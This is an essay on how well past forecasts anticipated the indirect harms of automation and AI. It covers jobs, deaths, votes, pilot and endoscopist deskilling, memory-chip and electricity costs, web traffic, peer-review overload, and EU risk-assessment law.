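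OTA compared two ways of estimating job losses. Engineers list the tasks in a job and judge which ones a machine could do. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University applied this method to 3.6 million metalworking jobs and estimated that simple robots could eventually take over about 560,000 and more advanced robots about 1.5 million. But a firm might not buy a robot just because it could do the work. Economists instead model how much labour and equipment each industry needs. Wassily Leontief and Faye Duchin of New York University used this approach and concluded that computers were unlikely to cause significant unemployment before 2000, partly because people would have to build the new equipment.

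OTA had doubts about both methods because firms in the same industry divided up work differently and nobody could predict which new products they would make. It concluded that the data could show only the likely direction of change, and gave no total of its own for jobs lost. It also thought technology mattered less for employment than what people bought and which countries they bought it from.

OTA called automation's effects on pay ambiguous, although it reprinted figures showing that jobs paying between 80% and 119% of average earnings fell from 35.9% of the total in 1960 to 27.8% in 1975, while the shares of better-paid and worse-paid jobs both grew. It thought automation might counter part of this trend by bringing factory and office work closer together and giving workers broader jobs.

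A year later, OTA's *Automation of America's Offices, 1985-2000* (1985) described how offices adapt to computers in stages. An office first uses computers to do its old work, then reorganises around them, and finally offers services that were impossible before, which may force competitors to follow. OTA expected growth in office jobs to slow and thought their number might eventually fall. It also warned that automating the tasks between clerical work and junior management would remove a route to promotion, especially for women and minorities. But computers would also make information cheaper, so people would want more of it, and OTA said forecasters could not tell which effect would be larger.

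The forecast for office employment was right about the direction. Administrative jobs in the United States kept growing until about 2000, then declined. OTA also advised Congress to improve its employment data, because the official job categories reflected old technologies and could hide early signs of trouble.

### What economists measured

The national forecast for factories was also correct. Unemployment fell from 7.5% in 1984 to 5.3% in 1989, and manufacturing employment stayed at roughly 17 to 18 million until 2000. OTA deserves some credit, because others had raised false alarms. In 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution told President Johnson that automation was breaking the link between jobs and income, but unemployment was below 4% two years later.

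The best-known estimate of robots' effect on jobs comes from *Robots and Jobs*, in which Acemoglu and Restrepo compared local labour markets across the United States. A struggling factory might buy robots and also cut staff for some other reason, so comparing areas by their robot purchases alone would mislead. Acemoglu and Restrepo instead predicted each area's exposure to robots from its mix of industries and how fast those industries had adopted robots in other countries, according to NBER's *Robots and Jobs in the US Labor Market*. Local factories could hardly influence either factor. The data covered 19 industries from 1990 to 2007. Areas that made cars had high exposure because carmakers in many countries bought robots.

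The published version of *Robots and Jobs* (2020) found that one more robot per thousand workers cut the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. Each robot eliminated about 3.3 jobs, according to Robohub's *How many jobs do robots really replace?*, and robots eliminated about 400,000 jobs in all, according to Sara Brown of MIT's business school. That was roughly 0.3% of the approximately 138 million jobs outside farming in the United States in 2007. OTA was right that the harm would be small nationally but severe in places like Michigan.

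A comparison between areas can't give a national total by itself. If robots in Michigan make cars cheaper, buyers in every state benefit, and the comparison doesn't measure this because it affects all areas alike. Acemoglu and Restrepo used a model of trade between areas to allow for such gains, so their national figures depend on the model as well as the data.

Trade with China is the main rival explanation for the decline of factory towns. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson estimated in 2013 that Chinese imports explained about a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007. Acemoglu and colleagues later estimated that Chinese competition led to the loss of 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs between 1999 and 2011, at least five times the estimate for robots. The two effects seem to be separate. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that exposure to robots was only weakly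 correlated with exposure to Chinese imports, and that the areas most exposed to robots had not been following a different trend before 1990.

OTA had recognised the importance of imports, but it was thinking mainly of countries such as Japan. It suggested that automation might bring some production back to the United States and cited AT&T, which was planning to make most of its consumer telephones there. Within about two years, AT&T was moving production of home telephones to Singapore.

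The effect of a firm's robots on employment also depends on how others respond. Acemoglu, Restrepo and Claire Lelarge found that French manufacturers that adopted robots tended to add staff, while their competitors cut more jobs than the adopters added. Someone who studied only the adopters would have concluded that robots create jobs. OTA had likewise seen small American workshops win more business after buying computer-controlled tools, but it did not estimate what happened to the workshops they outbid. In Germany, Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found that robots reduced manufacturing jobs but that new jobs in services made up for the loss.

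Medium-wage jobs kept disappearing, a pattern economists call job polarisation. Autor calculated that four groups of mid-skill occupations (sales, office work, skilled production and repair, and machine operation) fell from 57% of American employment in 1979 to 46% in 2009. Computers probably added to this trend, which also had other causes. The usual explanation is that computers took over routine tasks, which are common in these jobs, but not professional work or jobs such as cleaning and caring for people. However, OTA's figures show that medium-wage jobs were already disappearing before 1975, when factories had few robots and offices few computers. Zsófia Bárány and Christian Siegel trace the pattern back to the 1950s and attribute much of it to the growth of services.

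### From lost jobs to deaths and votes

In *Death by Robots?* (2022), Rourke O'Brien, Elizabeth Bair and Atheendar Venkataramani used a similar measure of exposure to study deaths. They estimated that each additional robot per thousand workers led to about eight more deaths a year per 100,000 men aged 45 to 54, and nearly four more per 100,000 women of that age. They attributed 12% of the rise in fatal drug overdoses among working-age adults to automation.

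The supply of drugs is a strong alternative explanation for the overdoses. Christopher Ruhm found that worsening economic conditions explained less than a tenth of the rise in drug deaths, and that the availability and price of drugs mattered much more. The two estimates are similar, and under both, most of the overdose epidemic had other causes.

OTA could have foreseen that unemployment caused by automation might lead to deaths. In 1976 the sociologist Harvey Brenner told Congress's Joint Economic Committee that a one-percentage-point rise in unemployment lasting six years would lead to about 37,000 deaths. The committee was one of the bodies that later requested OTA's study. Other researchers criticised Brenner's statistics, but the possible link between unemployment and deaths was well known.

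Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen found in 2018 that areas more exposed to robots had swung further towards Donald Trump in 2016. They calculated that Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have voted for Hillary Clinton if exposure had stopped growing in the years before the election. Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Kaveh Majlesi made a similar calculation for Chinese imports and got the same result for the same three states. Both can be right, because Trump won each state by less than one percentage point, so a small shift in votes from either cause could have decided the result. Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig linked exposure to robots with support for the radical right in western Europe, which makes a general effect on voting more plausible. A change in votes isn't necessarily a harm, but it affects people who live far from any factory.

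| Link in the chain | What OTA expected in the 1980s | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Robots cost few jobs nationally | Yes, for the 1980s | Strong |
| Metalworking regions suffer most | Yes, without a figure | Strong |
| Office jobs eventually decline | Possible | Strong, though the causes are mixed |
| Medium-wage jobs keep shrinking | Unsure, with automation perhaps slowing the trend | Strong for the trend, weaker for automation as its cause |
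| Firms without robots lose business and cut jobs | Saw the gains to users only | Good, mainly from France |
| More people die in exposed areas | No | Moderate |
| Exposed areas change how they vote | No | Moderate |

### Skills that fade with disuse

*The Effects of Programmable Automation on the Work Environment*, a chapter of OTA's 1984 report, may have been the best part of the study, though it was the least noticed. It describes visits by two researchers, who spent a day at each of seven small metalworking shops and three to eight days at each of three large manufacturers.

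In the small shops, computer-controlled tools let owners move decisions about cutting metal from machinists to programmers. Experienced machinists disliked the new machines unless they could program them. At the tractor manufacturer, people who ran large automated systems had little to do until an expensive system stopped, so they alternated between boredom and pressure. An electrician there enjoyed the challenge of repairing the equipment: "This new technology is scary as hell, but I love it." At the car plant, robots ended some exhausting welding jobs, but the new layout tied other workers to the pace of the assembly line.

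OTA blamed the way managers had organised the work, not the machines. It suggested letting machinists write and edit programs, and giving them regular turns on conventional machines for challenge and variety. The report also warned that users might assume the computer was right and undervalue experience.

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why lost practice could also be dangerous. Her short paper, "Ironies of Automation", drew on chemical plants, power stations and aircraft.

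1. Designers automate the parts of a job that they know how to automate and leave the rest to a person.
2. That person must watch the machine and take over when it can't cope, which happens rarely and usually when something has already gone wrong.
3. Taking over in an unusual situation demands more skill than routine work does, and leaves less time to think.
4. Manual skill and quick recall both depend on frequent use, but the machine now does the routine work that used to provide practice.
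5. People are also bad at watching for rare events, and laboratory studies suggested that their attention fails after about half an hour.

The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. Bainbridge added that the operators of her day had learned their skills by hand, before automation, and that the next generation would not have that experience. She suggested a short period of manual control in each shift, or practice in simulators, though simulators cannot prepare people for faults nobody has imagined.

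Her warning met much of the standard for a good one. She named the effect, the mechanism and the people whose skills would fade, and implied that this would happen about a generation later. She did not estimate how many accidents would result.

### Pilots

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to the 2012 final report by France's air accident investigators, ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected. The captain was resting. One of the two co-pilots pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift, and the crew never recognised the stall, although a warning sounded repeatedly. The aircraft hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

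The accident fits Bainbridge's argument closely. The automation suddenly handed control to the pilots in a rare situation, and they had seconds to work out what was happening. Neither co-pilot had been trained to fly the aircraft manually at high altitude or to deal with unreliable airspeed there. The harm was only partly indirect, because the blocked sensors were a malfunction. The indirect part came from how airlines and pilots had adapted to autopilots that nearly always worked.

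One accident can't show that automation had eroded the crew's skills. Crews on other Airbus aircraft had lost their airspeed readings in similar conditions and recovered. The cockpit also gave confusing signals. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed became very low, and could start again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose.

Simulator studies test this more directly. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. Their hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even though many said they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. Matt Ebbatson and colleagues (2010), however, found a link between how much pilots had recently flown by hand and how well they controlled their speed. Andreas Haslbeck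 and Hans-Juergen Hoermann (2016) compared short-haul and long-haul pilots and found that recent practice mattered more than total experience. Bainbridge was right that skills fade without use, but losing judgement may matter more than losing manual control.

She did not foresee that aviation authorities would come to rely on the autopilot too. From the late 1990s they let aircraft at cruising height fly 1,000 feet apart vertically instead of 2,000, provided an automatic system normally held their altitude. This saves fuel and makes room for more flights. It also leaves pilots with almost no chance to practise manual flying at the height where the Air France crew lost control.

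Flying became much safer over the same decades, partly because of automation. Bainbridge's argument explains some of the accidents that remain, but it doesn't show that airlines should have automated less.

### Doctors who use AI

Doctors performing a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, can now use AI that marks possible growths on the screen. Removing adenomas, growths that may become cancerous, helps prevent bowel cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma.

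Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and after its introduction. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him, and suggested overreliance on AI as a partial explanation.

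The drop remained after the researchers allowed for patients' age and sex, but other things had also changed. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Total examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the study had no data on how long they spent looking. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, also lists seasonal variation and changes in the mix of patients as possible explanations.

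Two further details make lost skill a less convincing explanation. After the software arrived, the detection rate with AI was 25.3%, lower than the doctors had achieved without it a few months earlier, although that difference could be chance. If the only problem had been working without the software's help, the rate with AI should have been at least as high as before. The doctors also worked without AI in almost half of their examinations, which gave them far more practice than pilots get at cruising altitude. Reduced attention or changed working conditions seem more likely than skills fading within three months.

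The finding still matters for how researchers test medical AI. Trials usually compare examinations with and without the software, often by the same doctors. Budzyń and colleagues point out that if using AI makes those doctors worse at working without it, the trial will exaggerate the software's benefit. The experiments on social media feeds had a related flaw, because the ranking also affected the comparison group.

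Later evidence about skill is more reassuring. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in the journal *Endoscopy*, describes a study by Okumura and colleagues that followed doctors at one centre for three years, with more than 4,700 matched examinations. The doctors' detection without AI did not get worse, and those who were already good at it improved. However, the researchers included developers of the software. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* also cites a prospective trial that found neither a gain nor a loss of skill.

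A letter in the same journal, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), describes a different problem in Okumura's data. It reports that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the group examined without AI, as well as more large adenomas. The letter suggests that the software draws doctors' attention to tiny growths and away from dangerous ones. Since this was not a randomised trial, the doctors may instead have used AI less often for patients they already suspected of having cancer. If the letter is right, the usual measure of skill could improve while patients' protection from cancer got worse, which would be another case of Goodhart's law.

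### How each method did

| Method | Did it foresee the harm? | Could it have? | Could anyone have acted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology assessment | Regional job losses, shrinking occupations, boredom and lost skill, all without sizes | Could have followed job losses into health | Yes. Congress could fund retraining, and factory owners could redesign jobs |
| Scenario planning | Political revolt, in a novel | Could have combined automation with a surge of imports | Yes, if a government had tied its plans to early signs of local decline |
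| Second-order red-teaming | No known exercise | Probably lost practice, less probably votes | Yes. Airlines and hospitals set their own training |
| Formal models | No mass unemployment before 2000 | Could have shown which towns were exposed, but not China's rise | Only with estimates for each area |

Kurt Vonnegut wrote the novel *Player Piano* (1952) after working for General Electric. In it, machines have taken over most jobs, and people who feel useless rise up against the engineers. Vonnegut saw that losing status could matter as much as losing income. But he imagined far greater unemployment than automation has caused, and he described only one possible future.

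Researchers who studied particular jobs closely foresaw more about mechanisms than national forecasters did. Bainbridge needed to know how memory and attention work, and these had not changed much by 2009. A national forecaster had to predict the price of robots, consumer demand, the size of the labour force and Chinese trade policy, and an error in any of them could make the forecast wrong. Researchers who visit a factory can also see adaptations that have already begun, such as an owner taking programming away from machinists.

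This advantage has limits. Bainbridge's paper is famous partly because later accidents seemed to confirm it, and nobody has counted the job studies whose predicted harms never came. Studying a single job also shows little about how many people a harm will affect, and visiting a machine shop would not have revealed the effect on elections. OTA sensibly addressed both problems by combining site visits with regional employment data, and estimating the losses in a few vulnerable towns would have made its work better still.

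Accurate warnings changed little, mainly because the people who could act on them had reasons not to. Workshop owners wanted the control that made machinists' jobs dull, and OTA acknowledged that improving those jobs would at some point conflict with that control. In 1988 Congress required large employers to give 60 days' notice of plant closures and expanded help for displaced workers, but two months' notice does not make up for the loss of a town's main employer. In aviation, practice in manual flying costs money, and the accidents it prevents are hard to see. The US Federal Aviation Administration did not formally urge airlines to promote more manual flying until January 2013, thirty years after Bainbridge's paper.

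Doctors also had an early warning. Budzyń and colleagues note that in 2019, two years before the Polish centres installed the software, Europe's professional society for the specialty advised caution about loss of skill. A clinic can easily act on that advice by switching the software off on some days and recording how many large growths its doctors find.

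## AI's effects on chips, electricity, the web and peer review

The AI boom started four chains of adaptation that researchers can now partly measure, in memory chips, electricity, the web and peer review. A clinic that worries about its doctors' skills can switch its software off for a day, but people who buy cheap phones have no such control over the data centres competing for the same memory chips.

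### Memory chips

Phones and computers use DRAM chips to hold what the device is working on and NAND chips to store files. AI processors use an expensive kind of DRAM called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made by stacking chips. As technology companies built data centres, the three largest memory makers (Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron) moved production to HBM and other server memory, which earn more. HBM needs more than twice as much silicon as ordinary DRAM for the same amount of memory, so a company that switches silicon to HBM loses more than two gigabytes of ordinary DRAM for each gigabyte of HBM it gains.

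Phone makers responded by raising prices, putting less memory into new phones and dropping cheap models. The market research firm IDC estimates that supply agreements and AI orders take up about half of available memory capacity (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*). IDC expects the average phone price to rise by 28.7% in 2026 and 16.5% in 2027. It forecasts that the number of phones under $200 will fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027.

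Higher memory costs hurt makers of cheap phones most because they have little profit to give up. *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026) reports that memory costs had risen by over 300% in a year. For a phone with $100 of parts, including $15 of memory, that adds more than $45. Sales of phones under $100 fell by almost 60% in the second quarter of 2026.

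Most of the people who lose out live far from the data centres. *Higher ASPs, lower unit volumes* (IDC, 2026) notes that nearly 60% of phones sold in Africa cost less than $150, and IDC expects some buyers to keep old phones, buy used ones or go back to phones without apps. In May, IDC (2026) forecast that phone shipments would fall 23% in the Middle East and Africa but only 6.3% in North America. Chipmakers gain some of what buyers lose and can use the profits to build new factories, but IDC does not expect relief before the second half of 2028.

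AI demand is the main cause of the shortage, though the chipmakers had also held back investment after losing money in 2023. Micron's chief executive mentioned both causes in December 2023, about two years before the shortage. He told investors in Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2024 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2023) that HBM "will constrain supply growth in non-HBM products", and that the company had said so before. This was good news for investors because it meant higher prices.

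In *2024 HBM Supply Bit Growth Estimated to Reach 260%*, the market analyst Wu (2024) expected HBM to take 14% of DRAM capacity by the end of that year. Two months later her firm, TrendForce, warned in *HBM3e Production Surge Expected to Make Up 35% of Advanced Process Wafer* (2024) that DRAM could run short unless manufacturers expanded capacity. That September the consultancy Bain (2024) advised companies that buy chips to sign long-term contracts. But Bain got part of the mechanism wrong when it suggested that AI features might prompt people to replace their phones and computers sooner. One of its scenarios had phone sales growing by 15% between 2023 and 2026.

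These warnings look clearer now than they did then. In the same month as Bain's report, the investment bank Morgan Stanley predicted a glut. It expected the supply of HBM to exceed demand by two-thirds and ordinary DRAM to decline through 2026 (TrendForce, 2024). *Analysts rebut Morgan Stanley’s chip winter view; oversupply unlikely* (Shim and Bae, 2024) quoted other analysts who thought this forecast was exaggerated. Still, a phone maker at the time would have found respectable forecasts of both a shortage and a surplus.

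Public bodies did little in response to the warning. The OECD's *AI-Driven Demand Predicted to Cause New Semiconductor Shortage* (2024), an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents, classed the shortage predicted in Bain's report as a possible future harm. None of these early warnings predicted that the cost would fall on buyers of cheap phones.

IDC did so in December 2025, when the shortage had already begun. Its *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (2025) gave two scenarios for 2026, and in the worse one phone shipments fell by 5.2% and prices rose by 6 to 8%. By February IDC forecast a 12.9% fall in shipments, and by August 16.7%. Its latest forecast is 14%, nearly three times its original worst case. The analysts knew the market well and had the mechanism right, but within about ten weeks their own forecast was outside their original range.

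### Electricity

PJM runs the grid for Washington, D.C., and 13 states in the eastern US, including Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else in the world. It pays power plants to be available when demand peaks, and sets the price in an auction that it normally holds three years ahead. When technology companies plan data centres, PJM raises its forecast of demand and buys more capacity, and utilities pass the cost on to all their customers.

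According to *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), an official New Jersey report, the capacity price jumped from $28.92 per megawatt per day for 2024/25 to $269.92 for 2025/26, and every later auction has ended above $320. A hypothetical household that draws three kilowatts at the peak would have paid about $32 a year at the first price and $296 at the second. Only customers whose utility owns its power plants are partly protected. In February 2025, New Jersey's regulator announced that typical household bills would rise by about 17 to 20% that June, mainly because of the 2025/26 auction.

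PJM's independent market monitor attributes $29.4 billion of charges in the last four auctions to data centres, or 46% of the total, Utility Dive reports. The monitor compared each auction with a hypothetical one that left out data centres' demand, but this doesn't account for how power companies might have planned differently without that demand. PJM (2025) also attributed to data centres nearly 5,100 of the 5,250 megawatts it added to its peak forecast for 2027/28.

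Utility Dive reports that in the December 2025 auction, about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion that the monitor attributed to data centres was for ones not yet built. The forecast itself therefore raises bills, and customers will have paid even if companies cancel the projects.

The New Jersey report also cites obstacles to building power plants, and investors' uncertainty about how much demand will come, as causes. Nationally, the evidence that data centres have raised prices is much weaker. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group's *Factors Impacting Retail Electricity Prices in the United States* puts average retail prices in 2025, after inflation, only 3% above 2019 and 6% below 2010. The *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) from the EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency, forecasts that wholesale prices will rise by 11% in 2026, mostly because of extreme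 weather. It forecasts a 41% rise in PJM's region.

New demand can lower bills, because more customers share the fixed cost of the grid. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group's *Retail Electricity Prices* (2026) found that prices had historically fallen in states where demand grew, though it warned that the PJM grid might be an exception. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026) notes that household prices in Virginia rose by about the average, while California had the steepest rise and few new data centres. That comparison may understate data centres' effect on prices, because developers have reason to choose states where power is cheap.

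In a simulation of 2030, *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (2026) found that data centres raised household costs more by driving up the price of power than by requiring stronger lines. If so, making data-centre companies pay for their own connections would leave most of the increase in place. In March 2026 Google, Meta, Microsoft and others promised at the White House to protect consumers from these costs. The head of PJM's market monitor says they can't keep that promise under PJM's current rules, and wants data centres either to contract for their own power plants or to buy capacity in a separate auction.

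On 3 November 2026, voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in ten states, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's "Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure". The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. A local ban can keep noise and water use out of a town, but it won't do much to hold down electricity bills if the developer builds elsewhere on the same grid.

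A utility planner in 2020 had good reason to distrust forecasts that computing would use much more electricity, because earlier ones had been wrong. In 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in *Forbes* that the internet already used 8% of American electricity, and that computers and the internet could use half within a decade. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that the 8% figure was about eight times too high. In 2007 the Environmental Protection Agency projected that data centres' consumption could nearly double by 2011 if efficiency trends did not change. The trends changed, and consumption was almost flat from 2010 to 2014.

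PJM gave one of the first warnings of the current problem. In February 2023, more than a year before prices jumped, it published a study of the decade to 2030. PJM warned that old plants might close faster than new ones opened while data centres increased demand. The study described a power shortage but did not cover what households would pay for electricity.

Virginia's legislature got that figure from its own research office, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission. In December 2024 the commission estimated that growing demand, mostly from data centres, could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill by 2040, before inflation. The estimate meets every part of the standard for a good warning except perhaps timing, because the first expensive auction had taken place five months earlier. It is also the best result for technology assessment among the cases examined here.

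### The web

For about twenty-five years, websites let search engines copy their pages because the search engines sent them visitors. The visitors saw adverts, bought subscriptions or, on sites such as Wikipedia, became contributors. AI systems also copy the pages, but they often answer users' questions themselves. Fewer people then visit the site, so the owner earns less or loses volunteers, and less new material is produced for people to read and for AI to learn from.

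The first part of this chain is fairly well measured. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of the Google searches that showed an AI summary and on 15% of those that did not. They clicked a link inside the summary only 1% of the time. Some of the gap may be due to the type of question, since Google tends to show summaries for questions with simple answers. Digital Content Next, a publishers' association, found that its members' visits from Google search fell by a median of 10% in May and June 2025 from a year earlier. Google replied that the total clicks it sent to websites were roughly stable, but gave no figures that outsiders could check.

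Wikipedia is getting fewer views from people and more traffic from crawlers, the programs that copy pages for AI companies and others. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, reported in October 2025 that human page views had fallen by about 8% in a year. It blamed both AI answers and young people's habit of looking for information on video apps. Crawlers also add to the site's costs, which donors cover. In April 2025, the foundation reported that the bandwidth used to download images and video had grown by 50% since January 2024, mostly because of crawlers.

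The best causal evidence comes from Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions. Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs compared it with similar sites in Russia and China, where people had less access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was then less useful. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to these other sites. Experienced users and beginners both posted less, so the site was losing more than easy questions. However, Gordon Burtch and colleagues found no such decline in programming communities on Reddit, perhaps because people go there for company as well as answers.

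Programmers benefit from chatbots, which reply in seconds and don't criticize them for asking a duplicate question. But the chats are private, so people who later have the same problem can't find the answers as they could on a public site.

Publishers have adapted by blocking crawlers. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, found in 2024 that more than a quarter of the most important sources in a widely used set of training data had barred crawlers, most of them within a single year. Blocking can also affect people who had nothing to do with AI. In August 2025 Reddit stopped the Internet Archive from saving most of Reddit's pages, saying that AI companies were taking Reddit content from the archive.

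Dario Taraborelli, then head of research at the Wikimedia Foundation, described this mechanism in 2015, long before chatbots, and called it a "paradox of reuse". The more usefully other services displayed Wikipedia's content, the fewer people would visit Wikipedia and learn that they could edit it. Two years later, Connor McMahon, Isaac Johnson and Brent Hecht tested whether reuse reduced visits, using a browser extension that changed people's search results. They found that Google's fact boxes, which were built partly from Wikipedia, did reduce visits to the site.

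Taraborelli named the effect, the mechanism and the victim seven years before ChatGPT, but gave no size or date. He was thinking of search engines and voice assistants. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues raised the loss of training data in July 2023, when the decline was already visible. In 2022, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues had made a better-known prediction that developers would run out of human-written text. They assumed that people would go on writing at much the usual rate, so they missed this chain of effects altogether.

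### Peer review

The time it took to write a scientific paper used to limit how many papers reviewers received, but AI has weakened that limit. Clear, well-organised writing was also a rough sign that the author understood the subject, and AI has made that sign less reliable.

In November 2026, the public list of submissions to the 2027 edition of STOC, one of the two leading conferences in theoretical computer science, had 1,665 papers, up from about 800 for each of the previous two editions. If each paper gets three reviews, that means almost 5,000 reviews instead of about 2,400, nearly all by unpaid volunteers.

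The conference's committee had expected trouble, writing in "STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies" (2026) that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Under the new rules, each author may submit at most five papers, submissions are public and name their authors, and every paper needs a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. Submissions still doubled, though they might have risen even more without the rules.

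The rules can also do harm. A reviewer who sees a famous name may be kinder to a weak paper, and when a student's paper is rejected, the rejection is now public. The effects have also reached hiring. Lance Fortnow's "How Will We Judge?" (November 2026) reports that a group of theory faculty want hiring committees to consider no more than three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward and to test how well candidates understand them.

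Some of the extra papers at STOC will contain good results that nobody would otherwise have found, because AI systems now prove new theorems. Peer review was already overloaded before chatbots. Submissions to NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, rose from about 1,700 in 2014 to 9,500 in 2020, as more people and money entered the field.

In *Science*, Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the effect of AI writing, using more than two million papers posted online. After authors appeared to start using AI, they posted about a third more papers in physics, mathematics and computing, and over half more in biology and the social sciences. The increase was largest for authors with Asian names, which suggests that AI helps people who don't write easily in English. But authors may also have started using AI just when they had more to publish, so AI may not explain the whole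 increase. The study also found that sophisticated prose was no longer a reliable sign that a paper would be published, because it went with a better chance of publication among papers written without AI but a worse one among AI-assisted papers.

Early concern about AI and peer review was mostly about issues other than the volume of submissions. When the machine learning conference ICML banned AI-generated text in January 2023, for example, it cited questions of originality and ownership. Others hoped that AI would ease the work of tired reviewers. It has probably saved them some time, but if reviewers let AI do the judging, authors will learn what it rates highly and write to suit it, as job applicants do with screening software.

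The general mechanism was much better known. In 1992 the theoretical computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed making a sender's computer solve a small puzzle for each email, so that junk mail would no longer be almost free to send. In 2004 the economist Timothy Van Zandt published a model in which cheap messages overload their recipients, and a charge for sending can leave even the senders better off. The model describes STOC fairly well if papers are treated as the messages.

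There were also practical warnings. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used a language model to write 1,001 comments on an Idaho health policy, more than half of all the comments the government received. In February 2023 the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* temporarily stopped accepting stories after about 500 machine-written ones arrived in three weeks. Honest scientists can also submit more papers, say five instead of two, but an academic could have missed the parallel because Weiss was demonstrating misuse and many of the magazine's contributors were chasing easy money.

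### Physical and institutional bottlenecks

The four cases only partly support the expectation that physical shortages are easier to foresee because silicon wafers and megawatts can be counted. The earliest warning that closely matched its causal chain was Taraborelli's, which concerned an institution. Warnings about chips and power came later but included figures and reached people who could use them. Factories and power plants take years to build, so an analyst can see a shortage coming. Nobody keeps similar counts of the hours reviewers can spare or the number of readers Wikipedia needs to recruit one new editor.

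Even the numerical forecasts were useful mainly for showing the direction of change, not its size. IDC's worst case was far too mild, and the 1999 electricity forecasts were far too alarming. The four chains were also chosen because they did harm, which makes the analysts look better at forecasting than they were.

No profession was consistently the first to warn of these effects. A chipmaker and then market analysts gave the early warnings about memory chips, a grid operator about electricity, and a researcher at the affected organisation about the web. Academics had the theory to anticipate the effects on peer review but did not apply it to themselves. The people who warned about memory chips, electricity and the web all worked closely with the scarce resource. None of them needed an elaborate method to see the problem, and formal methods contributed less to anticipating it than they did.

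| Chain | Technology assessment | Scenario planning | Second-order red-teaming | Formal models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | No known early study, but could have by 2024 | Named the victims once the shortage had begun, with too mild a worst case | No known exercise, but could have found the loss of cheap phones | Bain's model showed a shortage, but its phone scenario had sales growing |
| Electricity | Foreseen in Virginia, with a size and date, just after prices jumped | PJM foresaw tight supply in 2023, but not the bills | No known exercise, but could have | Could have, by rerunning the auction with higher demand |
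| The web | No known early study, but could have by 2017 | No known early set | No known exercise, but could have found that publishers would block crawlers | Could have given the direction, but not the size |
| Peer review | No known early study | No known early set | No known exercise, but could have by 2023 | Foreseen for messages in 2004, but not applied to papers |

Those who understood a problem often lacked a reason to prevent it or the power to do so. Micron stood to gain from the shortage it described to investors, and people buying $100 phones were unlikely to hear those calls. Wikipedia's staff had good reason to act but could not change how Google displayed answers. STOC was in the best position, because the same community wrote the papers, reviewed them and set the rules. It could have tried a limit on submissions in 2024, when a mistake would have meant losing a few papers at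 one conference.

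## Legal duties to assess foreseeable harm

Micron foresaw the memory shortage but had little reason to prevent it. EU law tries to give companies such a reason. The Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to assess the harm their services could do to society, and the European Commission can fine them for inadequate assessments. The AI Act puts a similar duty on developers of the most capable AI models. US federal law has no close equivalent, but listed companies must tell investors about serious risks. Researchers have compared these disclosures with what later went wrong.

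### What the largest platforms must do

The duty applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), which brings together national regulators, describes the process in its second report on the subject. Under Article 34 of the Act, each company must assess four kinds of "systemic risk" every year:

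- the spread of illegal content,
- negative effects on fundamental rights, such as freedom of expression,
- negative effects on public debate, elections and public security, and
- gender-based violence and negative effects on public health, children, and physical and mental well-being.

The Act covers "any actual or foreseeable negative effects" of these kinds, including effects on people who don't use the service. The company must consider how the design of its recommender system influences each risk. It must also assess the risks before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on them. Article 35 requires it to reduce the risks by reasonable, proportionate and effective means, and Article 37 requires a yearly independent audit. Companies publish the results, and the Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

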